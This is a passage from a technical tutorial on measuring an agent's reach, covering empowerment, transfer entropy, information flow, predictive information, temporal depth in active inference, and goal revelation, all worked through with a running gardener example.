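An investigator should report empowerment as a curve over horizons and influence as a curve over lags, never as a single number. The horizon curve shows how much the agent can do if it keeps acting, and the lag curve shows how long the effect of a fixed number of actions lasts. The investigator should also state the real duration of a step for both curves, because ten steps could mean ten milliseconds for a robot or ten nights for a shutter.

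The investigator should also state whether the agent follows fixed or reactive plans and whether the result is the final state or the whole path, because the curves depend on these choices. For a lag curve, readers also need to know how many actions came first and what the agent did afterwards. If a curve levels off, giving the highest value that the sensor allows helps readers tell whether the agent or the sensor has reached its limit.

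If the gardener sets the shutter each evening, its horizon curve is 0.531 bits at every horizon. The lag curve for a single setting falls from 0.531 bits after one night to 0.079 after five and 0.008 after ten. Her last setting would therefore have almost no influence on the shutter when she came back from a ten-day holiday, but the horizon curve doesn't show this.

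## Measuring exercised influence with transfer entropy

Empowerment measures what an agent could change. Investigators who want to know what it has changed often have only records of what happened, and transfer entropy is a popular measure for such records. It measures, in bits, how much one process's past improves prediction of a second process, beyond what the second process's own past provides.

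### Schreiber's definition

In 2000, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined the transfer entropy from a source Y to a target X as

T(Y → X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) log₂ [p(x′ | x, y) / p(x′ | x)],

where x′ is the target's next state, x is its last k states and y is the source's last l states. This is the conditional mutual information between the source's past and the target's next state, given the target's past. Directed information adds up terms of this kind over time.

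Suppose the gardener tosses a coin every evening to decide whether to hang a lantern at her gate. Each evening, her neighbour copies what the gardener did the evening before.

1. His past lanterns follow her coin tosses, so they don't help predict his next one. The uncertainty about it is 1 bit.
2. Once we know what she did last, the uncertainty is 0 bits.
3. The transfer entropy from her to him is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

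His lanterns don't help predict her next toss, so the transfer entropy from him to her is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If he misremembers one evening in ten, the transfer entropy from her to him falls to 0.531 bits.

The mutual information between her lantern one evening and his the next would also be 1 bit. The two measures can differ when the target's future can be predicted from its own past. If both lanterns are on timers that switch them on every other evening, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the transfer entropy is zero because her lantern adds nothing to the prediction of his. Schreiber found the same contrast in a simulated chain of 100 units, each influenced by the one before. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, with a mutual information of 1 bit and a transfer entropy of zero.

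### From a diary to a number

1. **Choose the history lengths.** If k is too short, the source gets credit for the target's own rhythm. Suppose two unconnected timers each run two evenings on and two off, one of them an evening ahead. With k = 1, the transfer entropy from the earlier timer to the later one is 1 bit. With k = 2 it is correctly zero.
2. **Choose the lag.** *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) recommends trying a range of lags, because in a system of two processes the transfer entropy is highest at the true delay. That holds for exact values. In simulations of signals confined to a narrow band of frequencies, *A whitening approach for Transfer Entropy* (2022) found that this kind of scan underestimated the delay.
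3. **Estimate the probabilities.** For yes-or-no records, the investigator can count how often each combination occurs. For continuous data, Lizier (2014), in *JIDT*, a software toolkit, offers binning, a fast method that assumes linear relationships, and slower ones that compare each data point with its neighbours.
4. **Correct for bias.** Shuffle the source's record, leave the target's alone, and calculate again. Repeat this many times and subtract the average from the original estimate. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) uses this correction for a generalised form of the measure.
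5. **Test the result.** The share of shuffled values at least as high as the original estimates how often chance alone would produce it.

The correction matters most with long histories. Suppose two lanterns are each lit or left dark by a separate coin toss every evening, and someone records them for a year. The true transfer entropy between them is zero. With k = 1 and l = 1 there are eight possible combinations, and the uncorrected estimate averages about 0.004 bits. With k = 5 there are 128 combinations, fewer than three evenings for each, and the average rises to about 0.08 bits. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (Kirkley, 2025) proposes a "reduced" transfer entropy that builds the correction into the formula, with no extra computation.

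Shuffling also destroys the source's own rhythm, which can make the test misleading. *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026) instead shifts the whole source record in time by a random amount. Trends can make the test misleading too. If both households hang lanterns more often in winter, shuffling across the whole year mixes the seasons and makes unrelated lanterns look connected. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests shuffling only within blocks of time, leaving out the period of change, conditioning on the cause of the change or comparing many separate runs. It also recommends reporting which of these was done, along with the estimator, its settings and an uncertainty interval.

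### Following influence down the hill

Calculating transfer entropy for each place and lag gives a map of exercised influence. Suppose the gardener sets the handle above the hillside gates afresh each minute, and the gates copy with the same delay and errors as before. Her transfer entropy to each gate, at the lag where it peaks, depends on how she uses the handle:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 |
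|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in minutes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Handle up half the time, in bits | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.198 | 0.125 |
| Handle up one minute in ten, in bits | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.074 | 0.046 |

With a cut-off of 0.1 bits, her exercised influence reaches four gates in the first case and two in the second, while her possible influence reaches four gates in both.

An investigator drawing a wiring diagram would condition on the gates between the handle and the gate being measured. This would be a mistake when measuring reach, because the transfer entropy from the handle to every gate after the first would then be zero.

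These values are averages over the whole record. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, calculate the logarithm separately for each place and moment:

t = log₂ [p(x′ | x, y) / p(x′ | x)].

They applied this to cellular automata of 10,000 cells over 600 steps. In one of them, rule 110, moving patterns called gliders cross a background that repeats every seven steps. Once k was at least 6, the background almost vanished from the map and the gliders stood out. At one point on a glider, a cell's next state had a probability of 0.038 given its own past and its right-hand neighbour, and became certain once the left-hand neighbour was also known. The local transfer entropy from the left-hand neighbour was therefore log₂ (1/0.038) = 4.7 bits. Local values can also be negative. At the same point, the right-hand neighbour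 alone was misleading because it lowered the probability of the actual next state from 0.16 to 0.038, giving about −2 bits.

A trail of high local transfer entropy shows where new information arrives, one cell at a time, but not how much of the glider's later course depends on the agent that launched it. To find that out, the investigator has to measure transfer entropy directly from the agent to each distant place, as with the handle and the gates.

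### Transfer without influence, and influence without transfer

Suppose the gardener hears a storm warning on the radio and shuts her greenhouse the same evening, while her neighbour hears it and shuts his a day later. If warnings come at random on half of all days, the transfer entropy from her greenhouse to his is 1 bit, though she has no effect on him. Conditioning on the warnings reduces it to zero, but this is possible only if someone recorded them. Schreiber faced this problem in recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea. More information seemed to pass from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but he acknowledged that both might be responding to an outside trigger.

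The opposite error occurs when two processes copy each other. Suppose that only one of the neighbours hangs a lantern on the first evening, and from then on each does what the other did the evening before. Both lanterns alternate, so each one's past predicts it perfectly and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. But if the gardener broke the pattern one evening, her neighbour's lantern would change the next evening. Two processes that alternate on their own would produce the same record, as Ay and Polani (2006) point out in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, so no analysis of that record can tell the two cases apart.

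In a third kind of case, the influence is real but belongs to two sources jointly. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the gardener tosses a coin each evening and toggles a lamp if it lands heads. The transfer entropy from coin to lamp is 1 bit. But neither the coin toss nor the lamp's previous state is enough on its own to help predict whether the lamp will be lit. The two together determine it, yet transfer entropy counts the whole bit as coming from the coin.

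In the staircase lamp example, the transfer entropy from each switch to the lamp is zero. Conditioning on the other switch raises each value to 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits about a lamp that has only 1 bit of entropy. James and colleagues accept that transfer entropy measures a reduction in uncertainty, but not that it measures a flow from one place to another. They suggest counting only the information that a source supplies alone, though researchers don't agree on how to calculate it. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) proposes one method, which gives an exclusive-or pair no flow from the source alone and 1 bit of joint flow.

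The coin is a less serious problem for measuring reach than the storm warning, because tossing the coin does change the lamp. The joint influence becomes a problem when the investigator divides credit between agents or adds up their influence.

### The regulator problem

Transfer entropy has the same weakness that made the gardener seem to have no influence on her well-watered soil. If a greenhouse heater keeps the temperature at exactly 20°C by running on cold days and staying off on mild ones, the transfer entropy from heater to temperature is zero.

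Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that continually adjusted its output to hold a variable steady against a changing disturbance. The output acted directly on the variable, but their correlation was 0.002. The output's correlation with the disturbance, which the controller did not sense directly, was −0.999. If the controller were a greenhouse heater, an analyst looking for strong correlations would link the heater to the weather and miss its effect on the temperature inside.

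Transfer entropy is a stronger test than correlation and might detect the small fluctuations that an imperfect controller leaves behind, but those fluctuations may be brief. Kennaway also simulated a capacitor with a randomly varying voltage across it. The voltage completely determines the current, yet even the mutual information between them disappeared when he took samples further apart than the time over which the voltage stayed correlated with itself.

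An experimenter can detect a controller by disturbing a system and finding that the expected change doesn't happen. If someone opens a greenhouse window on a freezing day and the temperature inside stays at 20°C, something must be compensating for the lost heat.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani proposed a measure based on intervention, which they compare to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. The information flow from A to B is

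I(A → B) = Σ p(a) p(b | set a) log₂ [p(b | set a) / Σ p(a′) p(b | set a′)],

where "set a" means that someone imposes the value a from outside. The first sum runs over all values of a and b, and the second over all values a′ of the source. The formula weights each value by how often the source normally takes it, so the sluice has an information flow of zero if nobody ever turns it. Empowerment would instead choose the weights that give the highest result.

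This resolves two of the errors. The flow between the greenhouses that respond to storm warnings is zero. The flow between the neighbours is 1 bit when they copy each other's lanterns and zero when their lanterns are on separate timers.

Information flow also detects the heater's effect. Suppose half of all days are cold and the rest are mild. Without heating, the greenhouse would be 10°C on a cold day and 20°C on a mild one, and heating adds 10°C. If the gardener sets the heater by tossing a coin, the temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits, which falls to 1 bit once we know the setting. The information flow is therefore 0.5 bits, compared with a transfer entropy of zero.

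The result also depends on which other variables the investigator holds fixed. If we fix the weather too, the heater's flow drops back to zero, because the formula uses the heater's normal settings for that weather, and on a cold day the heater is always on. With the staircase lamp, the flow from one switch is zero if we leave the other alone and 1 bit if we fix it. Intervention therefore doesn't settle how to divide joint influence, as James and colleagues suspected. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that both information flow and transfer entropy violate reasonable requirements for a measure of causal strength, even in networks of three variables or fewer.

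### What an analyst can afford

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures in rule 54, another cellular automaton with gliders. These were the average values from each cell to the one on its right:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, 16 past states | 0.080 |
| The same, also conditioned on the other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Conditioned on the other neighbour, 1 past state | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 0.523 |

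A cell's last 16 states are enough to predict the automaton's repeating background, so transfer entropy calculated with that history does not detect the influence between cells there. If the history includes only the cell's last state, which is the only part of its past that directly affects it, transfer entropy almost matches the information flow.

Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using information flow first to find the causes, then transfer entropy with a long history to study how the system processes information. Someone measuring reach mainly needs the first step. This is easy in a simulation, because the investigator can set any variable and rerun the simulation. With a person, an animal or a working machine, a few random interventions may be possible, such as asking the gardener to decide about her lantern by coin toss for a month.

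If only records are available, the back-door adjustment gives the information flow when its conditions hold. When they don't, the next best choice is transfer entropy with a short history, conditioned on the target's other causes. It is close to the information flow only if the source varies almost independently of those causes and the records cover all combinations of the source and those causes. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. If the records never include a short circuit near something flammable without another cause of fire, transfer entropy cannot connect the short circuit to the fire.

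The investigator must also rule out sources that could not have had an effect. In rule 54, a cell can influence only its immediate neighbours in one step, but Lizier and Prokopenko measured substantial transfer entropy from cells two places away. Those cells were merely correlated with the real cause. A map of reach based on transfer entropy alone would show influence travelling twice as fast as the automaton allows.

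## Measuring how far ahead an agent predicts and plans

An agent can predict many things it can't affect, just as the gardener can predict an eclipse, so a map of its influence doesn't show how far ahead it looks. Reach here means how far into the future an agent's predictions extend, and how much of that future can guide its choices. One relevant quantity is predictive information, from the study of time series, which is the mutual information between a process's past and its future. Another is temporal depth, from a theory of behaviour called active inference, which is the number of future steps an agent's model represents when the agent evaluates actions.

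### Bits shared by the past and the future

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, calculated predictive information from the entropies of records of different lengths. For a process whose statistics stay the same over time, let S(T) be the entropy of a record T steps long. The predictive information between T past steps and T′ future steps is then

I = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

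For a series of independent coin tosses, the entropy of the whole record is the sum of the entropies of its parts, so I is zero.

Suppose nobody touches the garden shutter, and the wind moves it to its other position on one night in ten. The first night of any record has an entropy of 1 bit, and each later night adds 0.469 bits. Three nights of past and five nights of future therefore share

1.938 + 2.876 − 4.283 = 0.531 bits.

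Any other lengths give the same answer, because last night's position already contains all the information about the future that the earlier nights hold. A record of a thousand nights holds about 470 bits, of which 0.531 help with prediction. Bialek and colleagues show that this share shrinks towards zero as the record grows, as long as the process keeps producing new randomness.

They also let the future run on without end and examined what happens as the record of the past gets longer. Predictive information can behave in three ways:

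| With a longer record, predictive information | What there is to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| levels off | only the recent past, or the point reached in a cycle | the shutter in the wind |
| grows as a logarithm | a fixed number of unknown constants | seeds with an unknown germination rate |
| grows as a power | ever finer detail, with no fixed number of constants | an unknown smooth curve relating watering to yield |

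In the logarithmic case, each doubling of the record eventually adds half a bit of predictive information for every unknown constant. Suppose all the seeds in a sack have the same unknown chance of germinating, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Sowing 100 seeds gives about 2.7 bits of information about how the rest will do, and sowing 400 gives about 3.7. Power-law growth is faster, and with an exponent of ½, a record four times as long gives twice as much predictive information.

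Bialek and colleagues produced all three patterns in simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. Predictive information levelled off when neighbouring spins interacted with a fixed strength, grew logarithmically when they redrew that strength every 400,000 spins, and grew as a power law when distant spins also interacted. They mention hints that language follows a power law too.

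### The same total at different distances

Total predictive information doesn't show how far ahead anyone can predict. A lantern on a timer that lights every other evening has a predictive information of 1 bit, and seeing it on one evening is enough to know whether it will be lit on any later evening. Suppose instead that the gardener tosses a coin every evening and chalks two results on a board, tonight's and last night's. Tonight's board gives 1 bit about tomorrow's, because tonight's result will still be on it, but nothing about the board after that. The total is again 1 bit, but tonight's board only helps predict the next evening's.

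The shutter falls between these cases. Its last position gives 0.531 bits of information about the next night and 0.079 bits about the fifth, but the total stays at 0.531 bits because the information about later nights repeats part of the information about the first. To measure how far ahead the prediction extends, the investigator has to plot the information against the delay and choose a cut-off, as when measuring influence.

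The shutter's predictive information also doesn't depend on an agent, since it describes a process that runs by itself. To measure what an agent can predict, the investigator has to replace the record of the past with the agent's own memory. If the gardener last saw the shutter two nights ago, her memory gives 0.320 bits about its position tonight and 0.198 bits about its position tomorrow. A memory can never give more information about the future than the full record, and it usually gives less.

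Ay and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, applied predictive information to a robot's sensor readings. They wanted to classify behaviour and to find a quantity that a robot could maximise while developing behaviour by itself. A parked robot whose readings never change has zero predictive information, as does one whose readings jump independently at random from one moment to the next. In their wheeled robot, the value was highest for behaviour that explored the surroundings and responded to them. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, introduced a version that is local in time, for robots whose behaviour keeps changing. Both versions favour a mixture of variety and regularity, which a robot can achieve without planning ahead.

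### Active inference from the ground up

Active inference treats perceiving and acting as parts of one calculation. It grew out of Friston's free energy principle. The agent infers the state of the world with a generative model, a set of probabilities for how its observations arise. In the version with discrete steps that Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2017) use in *Deep temporal models and active inference*, the model contains:

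- the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world;
- the probability of moving from one state to another under each action;
- the agent's beliefs about the starting state;
- the agent's preferences, written as the probability of each observation.

Writing preferences as probabilities means the agent expects the observations it prefers. Pain, for example, counts as a surprising observation, and the agent acts to avoid surprises.

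In this literature, a policy is usually a fixed sequence of actions, rather than a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent scores every policy by its expected free energy, G, and favours low scores. For one future step,

G = Σ q(o) ln [q(o) / p(o)] + Σ q(s) Hₛ.

Here q(o) and q(s) are the probabilities of observations and states that the agent predicts under the policy, p(o) is its preference for each observation, and Hₛ is the entropy of the observations in state s. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the state. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, each equal to about 1.443 bits.

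The same score also equals −Σ q(o) ln p(o) minus the information that the agent expects to gain about the state. The first term is small when the agent expects outcomes it wants, so a low score can come from expecting those outcomes or from expecting to learn about the state.

Take the garden tap with unreliable pressure, which wets the bed half the time when it is open and never when it is shut. Suppose the gardener's preferences are 0.9 for a wet bed and 0.1 for a dry one, and she can see the bed clearly, so there is no ambiguity. Leaving the tap shut scores ln (1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. Opening it scores

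½ ln (0.5/0.9) + ½ ln (0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats.

She chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(−G), which is 0.1 for leaving the tap shut and 0.6 for opening it. She therefore opens it with probability 0.6/0.7, or 86%.

The agent scores a policy several steps long by adding up the scores of the individual steps. Temporal depth, in its first sense, is the number of steps in this sum.

### A bean crop at three depths

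Suppose the gardener can either grow beans in a bed or leave it alone. Sowing takes a day of hard work in the first month, weeding takes less work in the second, and she picks the beans in the third. Nothing is uncertain, so G is the total undesirability of the outcomes. Compared with leaving the bed alone, sowing adds 1 nat to G, weeding adds 0.5 and the harvest subtracts 3.

| Depth in months | Costs and gains counted | G for beans | Chance of sowing |
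|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 + 0.5 − 3 | −1.5 | 82% |

Depth three is the only depth at which she usually sows. She is even less likely to sow at depth two than at depth one, because at depth two her plan includes the weeding but not the harvest. Planning slightly further ahead can therefore make an agent behave less like a far-sighted one.

The gardener's choice also depends on when she first meets the task. If a neighbour has already sown the beans, a gardener with depth two counts both the weeding and the harvest at the start of the second month. Her score is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and she carries on with a probability of 92%. With depth one, she counts only the weeding and carries on with a probability of 38%. An investigator could therefore offer an agent the same task at different stages and note the earliest stage at which it accepts.

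### Planning with beliefs about later beliefs

A fixed sequence of actions can't make use of what the agent will learn on the way. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, replaced fixed sequences with a search through possible futures. Their agent works out what it would believe after each action and observation, and what it would do next given those beliefs:

1. Take one possible action and predict the observations that could follow.
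2. For each observation, update the beliefs about the state as if that observation had arrived.
3. Score each possible next action from those updated beliefs, by the same procedure.
4. Average these later scores, weighting each observation by its probability and each action by how likely the agent would be to choose it.
5. Add the average to the risk and ambiguity of the first action. Stop the repetition at the chosen depth.

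The recursion in sophisticated inference resembles the Bellman equation, the standard planning rule that the value of a state includes the value of what can follow it. The recursion uses beliefs about states instead of the states usually used in the Bellman equation, so the agent can plan to gather information and then use it.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues tested this on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms held a reward and the other a punishment, and a cue in the lower arm correctly indicated which arm held the reward 95% of the time. The rat had two moves in each of 32 trials. With a planning depth of two, it went to the cue and then to the reward. After the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left, and by trial 16 the rat had learned to go straight there.

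The rat with a planning depth of one also tended to visit the cue, although it was less sure of its choice. It valued the information for its own sake, without considering how it could use it. It started going straight to the reward at trial 10, earlier than the rat with greater depth. Judging depth by how soon each rat stopped visiting the cue would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order.

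The rats began to behave differently when the researchers made the cue mildly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The rat with depth two still visited it and switched at trial 12. The rat with depth one stayed at the starting point on every trial, avoiding punishment but never getting a reward. When both arms seem equally likely, the cue gives about 0.49 nats of information, which is less than its penalty. Its full value includes the reward on the next move, which a search of depth one leaves out.

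A second simulation required deeper planning. A rat had to reach a target near the centre of an eight-by-eight grid in which some cells gave mild shocks. It preferred cells closer to the target. With a planning depth of one or three, it stopped on the wrong side of a barrier of shock cells because every short excursion looked worse than staying put. With a depth of four, it took the shortest route.

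### Searches that stop early

The depth a researcher sets can differ from the distance a search covers. In the grid, the rat had five actions and 64 possible locations, and Friston, Da Costa and colleagues put the number of potential paths at about ten billion for a depth of four. Their program evaluated only several hundred of these paths because it abandoned any branch whose action or observation had a probability below 1/16.

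*On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) warns that this shortcut can miss preferred observations deeper in the tree. In the bean example, suppose sowing cost 3 nats instead of 1, and the search judged actions by their immediate cost before going further. Sowing would have a probability of 1/(1 + e³) = 4.7%, below the threshold of 6.25%, so the search would abandon it in the first month and never evaluate the harvest, however large, even with a nominal depth of three.

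Another way to reduce the work is to start from the last step and go backwards, so that each step needs only the stored result of the step after it. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) describes sophisticated inference in this backward form and connects it with dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve long problems by reusing the answers to shorter ones. For the beans, the harvest scores −3, so a bed that is ready to weed scores 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and sowing scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

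Long delays remain difficult for active inference agents. According to *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (2025), practical versions still rely on accurate immediate predictions and exhaustive planning.

### Layers that run at different speeds

Temporal depth can also mean that a generative model has several layers, with each step of a higher layer lasting for a sequence of steps in the layer below. Friston, Rosch and colleagues compare this to a clock, whose second hand completes a full circle for each tick of the minute hand. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* uses the example of reading, in which letters depend on slower-changing words, words on sentences, and sentences on a story.

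According to *The active construction of past episodes*, each state of the higher layer predicts a short episode in the layer below by predicting that layer's initial state and transition probabilities. For the gardener, "summer" in the higher layer could predict a run of warm days and dry soil in the lower one.

*The graphical brain* distinguishes a model's layers, which run at different timescales, from the time horizon set by the length of a policy. Adding layers can extend how far ahead a model plans without lengthening the policy at any layer. Suppose a model has three layers that each plan four steps ahead, and each step in one layer lasts as long as four steps in the layer below. The top layer then plans 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the fastest steps ahead. With three possible actions at each step, a single layer planning that far would have to consider about 3 × 10³⁰ sequences, while each of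 the three layers has only 81. This reduction works only if the higher layers keep the details that matter to the choice.

Layers also affect where an investigator should look for goals. Friston, Rosch and colleagues write that preferences usually belong only to the highest layers, and that action at the lower layers serves only to reduce uncertainty. In their simulated reader, the lower layers control where the eyes go next, and the top layer holds the goal of reporting the right answer. An investigator who measured only the planning of eye movements would find that the reader plans a few glances ahead, but would miss that goal.

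### Depth as a horizon of concern

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose temporal depth as an objective criterion for separating systems that can represent what would happen under actions they have not taken from systems that merely follow a course, such as the weather or evolution. They say that only the first kind has goals in the full sense. A thermostat corrects a deviation as it occurs, whereas a planner can act on one before it happens.

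On this proposal, depth would give the time dimension of an agent's concern, meaning how far ahead an outcome can be and still affect what the agent does. The best argument for it is that an outcome beyond the last step doesn't appear in the sum that defines G, so changing that outcome can't change the choice. If the bean harvest were worth 300 nats instead of 3, a gardener planning by explicit search to a depth of two would still sow only 18% of the time. The two maze simulations support the argument because the rat's behaviour changed when the researchers kept its preferences the same and changed only its depth.

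However, this shows only that depth can limit concern. An agent may represent an outcome without having any preference about it, as the gardener does with her eclipse. Depth also measures only time, not space, so a plan for the next hour could cover a single flowerpot or the entire valley.

The limit has exceptions. The rat in the grid reached its target within eight moves while planning only four at a time, because its preference for cells closer to the target guided it before the target came within its search. If the rat had ranked cells by the length of the best route around the barriers instead of by their closeness to the target, planning one move ahead would have been enough. Kaplan and Friston had already addressed the same navigation problem in 2018 with a prior designed around the grid's layout. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues left that prior out to test whether deep search could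 solve the problem.

### Habits that look like foresight

A shallow agent can learn such guidance. Suppose the gardener has grown beans for years and has learned that a freshly sown bed has a score of −2.5, the same figure the backward calculation produced. She no longer thinks about weeding or harvests. At depth one, her score for sowing is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and she sows 82% of the time, as she would at depth three.

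In reinforcement learning, the stored figure is called a value function. A habit can be simpler, since a rule such as "sow in April" requires no stored figure. In both cases, past experience of the distant outcome has shaped the behaviour, and the agent does not search ahead when it acts. Natural selection can have the same effect over generations, so a squirrel that buries nuts in autumn need not represent the winter.

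Active inference researchers use this equivalence. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues cite work that trained a network to approximate expected free energy directly, instead of calculating it by search each time. The trained network might choose the same actions as a deep planner while searching much less deeply. If temporal depth is used to measure concern, the two agents would then get different values, even though no observer could tell their behaviour apart in the conditions they were trained for.

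Defenders of the measure can reply that the two agents do differ, because only the planner would respond properly to a change it had never met before. This is a good reply, but it makes depth a claim about what happens inside the agent or how it behaves in new conditions, so ordinary behaviour is not enough to establish it.

### Identifying depth from data

Researchers know a simulated agent's search depth because they set it, but the generative model they attribute to an animal is itself a hypothesis. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) discusses cultures of neurons that learned to play the video game Pong, and states that one can interpret their activity as minimising free energy. This interpretation may fit the activity well, but it doesn't show that the culture performs a search of any particular depth.

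In statistics, a quantity is unidentified when different values of it predict the same data. The gardener's planning depth is unidentified in the bean example, because a gardener who plans to depth three and one who plans to depth one with a learned value would both sow 82% of the time. More records can distinguish the two only if conditions change so that their predicted behaviour differs.

An experimenter could make them differ by announcing in March that this year's beans will be worthless:

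| | Chance of sowing before the news | Chance of sowing just after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Depth three, planning afresh | 82% | 18% |
| Depth one, with a learned value | 82% | 82% |

The planner stops counting the harvest's value at once, while the other gardener keeps using the old value until a disappointing season changes it. A single refusal to sow would favour planning as the explanation by about 4.5 to 1, and refusals from two separate gardeners of the same kind would favour it by about 20 to 1. The experimenter has to read the result before the first worthless harvest, because after that a learned value can change too.

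Even this test excludes only rules that ignore the news. A value function trained on similar announcements could take the news as an input and give the right answer without any search. Testing with unfamiliar changes makes that explanation less likely, but some lookup rule could always reproduce the observed choices.

The gardener may also refuse to sow because she doesn't like beans, finds digging unusually tiring, or believes the seeds are dead. An investigator can check whether she likes beans by seeing if she picks ripe ones, and whether she thinks the seeds are dead by asking her to bet on whether they will come up. Curiosity causes the opposite error, making an agent seem to plan further ahead than it does. The rat with a depth of one visited the cue because it was informative, and an observer could easily have mistaken this for a plan to use the information.

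The number of steps also depends on how the analyst divides time. The bean plan is three steps deep if each step is a month, and about ninety if each step is a day. In a layered model whose top layer works in seasons, it is a single step. When several agents act, the analyst also has to decide whose actions to count. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the search alternates between the agent's own actions and another agent's, so a sequence of four actions includes only two of the agent's own.

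Anyone reporting an agent's depth should therefore give a duration as well as a number of steps, and list the shallower explanations that the evidence rules out. For the gardener who stopped sowing when she heard the news, they could report that an outcome two months after sowing affected her choice, and that a fixed value for a sown bed can't explain the change.

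## Separating the capacity for influence from the scale of goals

How far a system's influence extends can differ greatly from how far its goals extend. A virus can cause schools to close on every continent without having any goals. A retired teacher may care about the state of the oceans in the next century and have almost no effect on them. These cases are easy to distinguish because we already know what goals, if any, each has. Separating the two kinds of reach by measurement requires a model that contains both influence and goals.

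### Three scores for one gardener

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare three scores in such a model. A person pursues one of N candidate goals over a fixed number of steps, alongside a robot that doesn't know which goal the person has.

Suppose the gardener has four beds, each with its own valve, and today she wants to water exactly one of them. She can open one valve or leave them all shut. Each valve works nine times in ten, and otherwise no water comes.

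- Closed-loop empowerment, the largest directed information from her actions to the whole sequence of states, is 1.92 bits. It takes no account of goals.
- Individual power, a measure that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed, starts from the probability C that she would attain each goal if she pursued it. It combines these as log₂ Σ C^ζ, where a larger ζ gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. With ζ = 1, it is log₂ (4 × 0.9) = 1.85.
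- Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal and the sequence of states. A wet bed identifies her goal, which is worth 2 bits, and this happens nine times in ten. A dry garden reveals nothing, so goal revelation is 1.8 bits.

Individual power can also discount each goal by how long it takes to attain, but the figures here leave that discount out.

### Why the scores form a chain

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

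floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment,

where the directed information is what her actual behaviour generates. In the garden, the four values are 1.37, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.92 bits.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses her goal from which bed gets wet. No two candidate goals can be satisfied together, so the observer guesses correctly at least as often as she succeeds, which is 90% of the time. Fano's inequality then limits the observer's remaining uncertainty to 0.469 + 0.1 × log₂ 3 = 0.63 bits, so the observer learns at least 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits about her goal. The floor rises with individual power and reaches the full 2 bits when she can attain every goal with certainty.

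The middle step holds because her goal can affect the garden only through her actions. The two values are equal here because her goal fully determines her actions. If she also tossed a coin to decide which side of the path to walk on, her actions would generate one more bit of directed information, but that bit would contain no information about her goal.

The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways she could act, including the way she pursues her goals.

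According to the paper, the language model Claude derived the proofs and drafted the text under one author's direction. Each step follows in a few lines from a known result, so readers can check the chain. The modeller supplies the list of goals and the number of steps, which is a more important limitation. A model of one day's watering doesn't include the gardener's wish for full-grown oaks, so the chain relates influence to the goals it is given but doesn't measure how large her goals are.

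### Influence over things nobody wants

None of the inequalities works in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this first with a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and stands beside a board of seven switches. The robot decides whether the rooms or the switches respond. The person has three steps:

| What responds | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
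| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the rooms, the person can enter one of four at any step and stay there, or never enter one, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits. A robot trying to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and keep every room shut. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

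The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but would still be standing outside it.

This example proves only that the failure is possible. Its seriousness in other cases depends on how much of an agent's influence is over things that don't matter to any candidate goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. If an investigator defines the state to include the position of each particle, influence over those positions could account for most of a high empowerment value.

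The second failure comes from rewiring, as when someone swaps the garden's pipes so that each valve waters the next bed along. Goal revelation stays at 1.8 bits and empowerment at 1.92, but the gardener's chance of watering the bed she wants falls from 0.9 to zero, and the floor also falls to zero.

This result assumes that she keeps pursuing each goal in the same way. If she noticed the swap, she could open a different valve and succeed as often as before. So individual power depends on what she knows as well as on what is possible in the garden, and its value could be low just because she hasn't worked out how the pipes connect.

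### What records reveal about goals

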